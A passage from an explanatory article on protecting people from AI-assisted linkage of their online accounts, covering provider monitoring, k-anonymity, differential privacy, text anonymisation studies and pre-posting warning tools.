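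Monitoring might work better than refusals, since a company can look at many requests together. Thousands of personal profiles followed by thousands of comparisons would form a recognisable pattern. But a hospital that removes duplicate patient records might produce a similar pattern, and the company would have to examine more of its customers' private data to tell the two apart. Lermen and colleagues' LinkedIn test also used models from three companies, so no single company would have seen the whole process. Lermen and colleagues propose monitoring but do not estimate how many attempts it would catch.

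People can run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, without any company seeing their requests. Two of the five best configurations in Wen and Li's main test used such models. Developers can train these models to refuse, but can't monitor how people use them or withdraw copies already downloaded.

### Protecting text before releasing it

Organisations that publish data about people have two well-known formal safeguards. Under k-anonymity, each record must look the same as at least k − 1 others on the attributes that could identify someone. Suppose a hospital wants to publish a staff survey that includes Nora, a 43-year-old pharmacist from a small town. It could change her entry to "health worker, 40–49", name only her region, and make other entries less specific in the same way until at least five match. Someone who knew Nora's age, job and town could then narrow the search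 to no fewer than five entries.

Even in a table, this may not be enough. If all five people said they were getting divorced, an outsider would learn that Nora was getting divorced. Beigi and Liu describe this weakness and later versions of the idea that require more variety within each group.

It is unclear which attributes to generalise in free text. A table has a column for age, but a user might reveal theirs by mentioning a school reunion, and any unusual phrase could identify them. Because hardly any two people have written the same posts, a publisher would have to remove nearly everything useful from five posting histories to make them indistinguishable.

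Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect what an organisation publishes. A method K satisfies it if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record and any set of results R,

Pr[K(D₁) is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) is in R]

A smaller privacy budget, ε, gives stronger protection. With a budget of 0.1, including a record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. A budget of 10 guarantees almost no protection, because including a record can multiply that probability by about 22,000.

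The method works well for counts. Suppose a forum wants to publish how many members mention recumbents, counting each member once. Any one member can change the total by at most one, so the forum adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε at 0.5, the published number is off by about two on average, and nobody can tell from it whether a particular member is included.

Free text is much harder to protect than totals because readers want the posts themselves. Protection also depends on what counts as one record. A guarantee that covers a single post offers little assurance to someone who has written 500 related ones. Beigi and Liu note that dependence between records weakens the protection.

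One way to apply differential privacy to text is to replace words at random, with a privacy budget for each word. Li and colleagues included this method in their test of 53 interviews. With a budget of 10 per word, none of the three models identified anyone, but the text kept none of its useful information. With a budget of 140, the text kept 59% of that information and the models identified 4 to 10 people. AURA kept more information and protected people at least as well against each model, but it has no mathematical guarantee.

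Another approach is to train a model on the private records and publish artificial records it generates. Xin and colleagues found that adding differential privacy to this process cut the share of information an outsider could recover from medical records from 48% to 10%, even with a very loose privacy budget of 1,024. But a model given the artificial patient descriptions answered 42% of the medical questions correctly, compared with 44% when it had no descriptions.

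A publisher can also try to re-identify people in its own data before releasing it. Li and colleagues recommend doing this with several models and telling participants about the remaining risk. Anthropic's interviewees had consented to publication, but Li argues that the release emphasised the benefits and played down the chance that someone would identify them. If a stronger model comes out later, repeating the test can't protect people whose text is already public.

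### Warning people before they post

A warning tool could help Nora notice, before she posts, that mentioning the recumbent might link her accounts. Halimi and Ayday designed a faster matching method as a step towards a tool that would show people their linkage risk as they write. Their earlier method, the Hungarian algorithm, becomes slow in large networks because doubling the number of users on each site requires about eight times as much computation. The newer method requires about four times as much and is similarly accurate. They tested how well it matched accounts but did not test whether warnings changed what people wrote.

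Anonymisation tools could give more specific advice. Staab and colleagues suggest showing writers what a model has guessed about them, so they can decide whether a post is safe enough. Wen and Li's small model could highlight risky passages instead of removing them. It marked 2.7% of the characters in the test interviews, which is probably few enough for a writer to review by hand. Wen and Li have not yet tested it on other kinds of text or against new attackers.

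University at Buffalo's *Real-time privacy leak detection could make AI chats safer* (2026) describes related research on warning people before they send private information to a chatbot. Anyone can compare a forum post with other accounts, whereas a chatbot message goes to a company.

To warn Nora about linkage, a tool would need to check her earlier posts as well as the new one, since a fourth mention of hospital shifts may matter only because of the first three. It would work best if it could also read her named account. An online service that stored posts from both accounts would hold a record of the connection she wants to hide, and a data breach or a subpoena could expose it. A model running on her own computer would avoid that risk.
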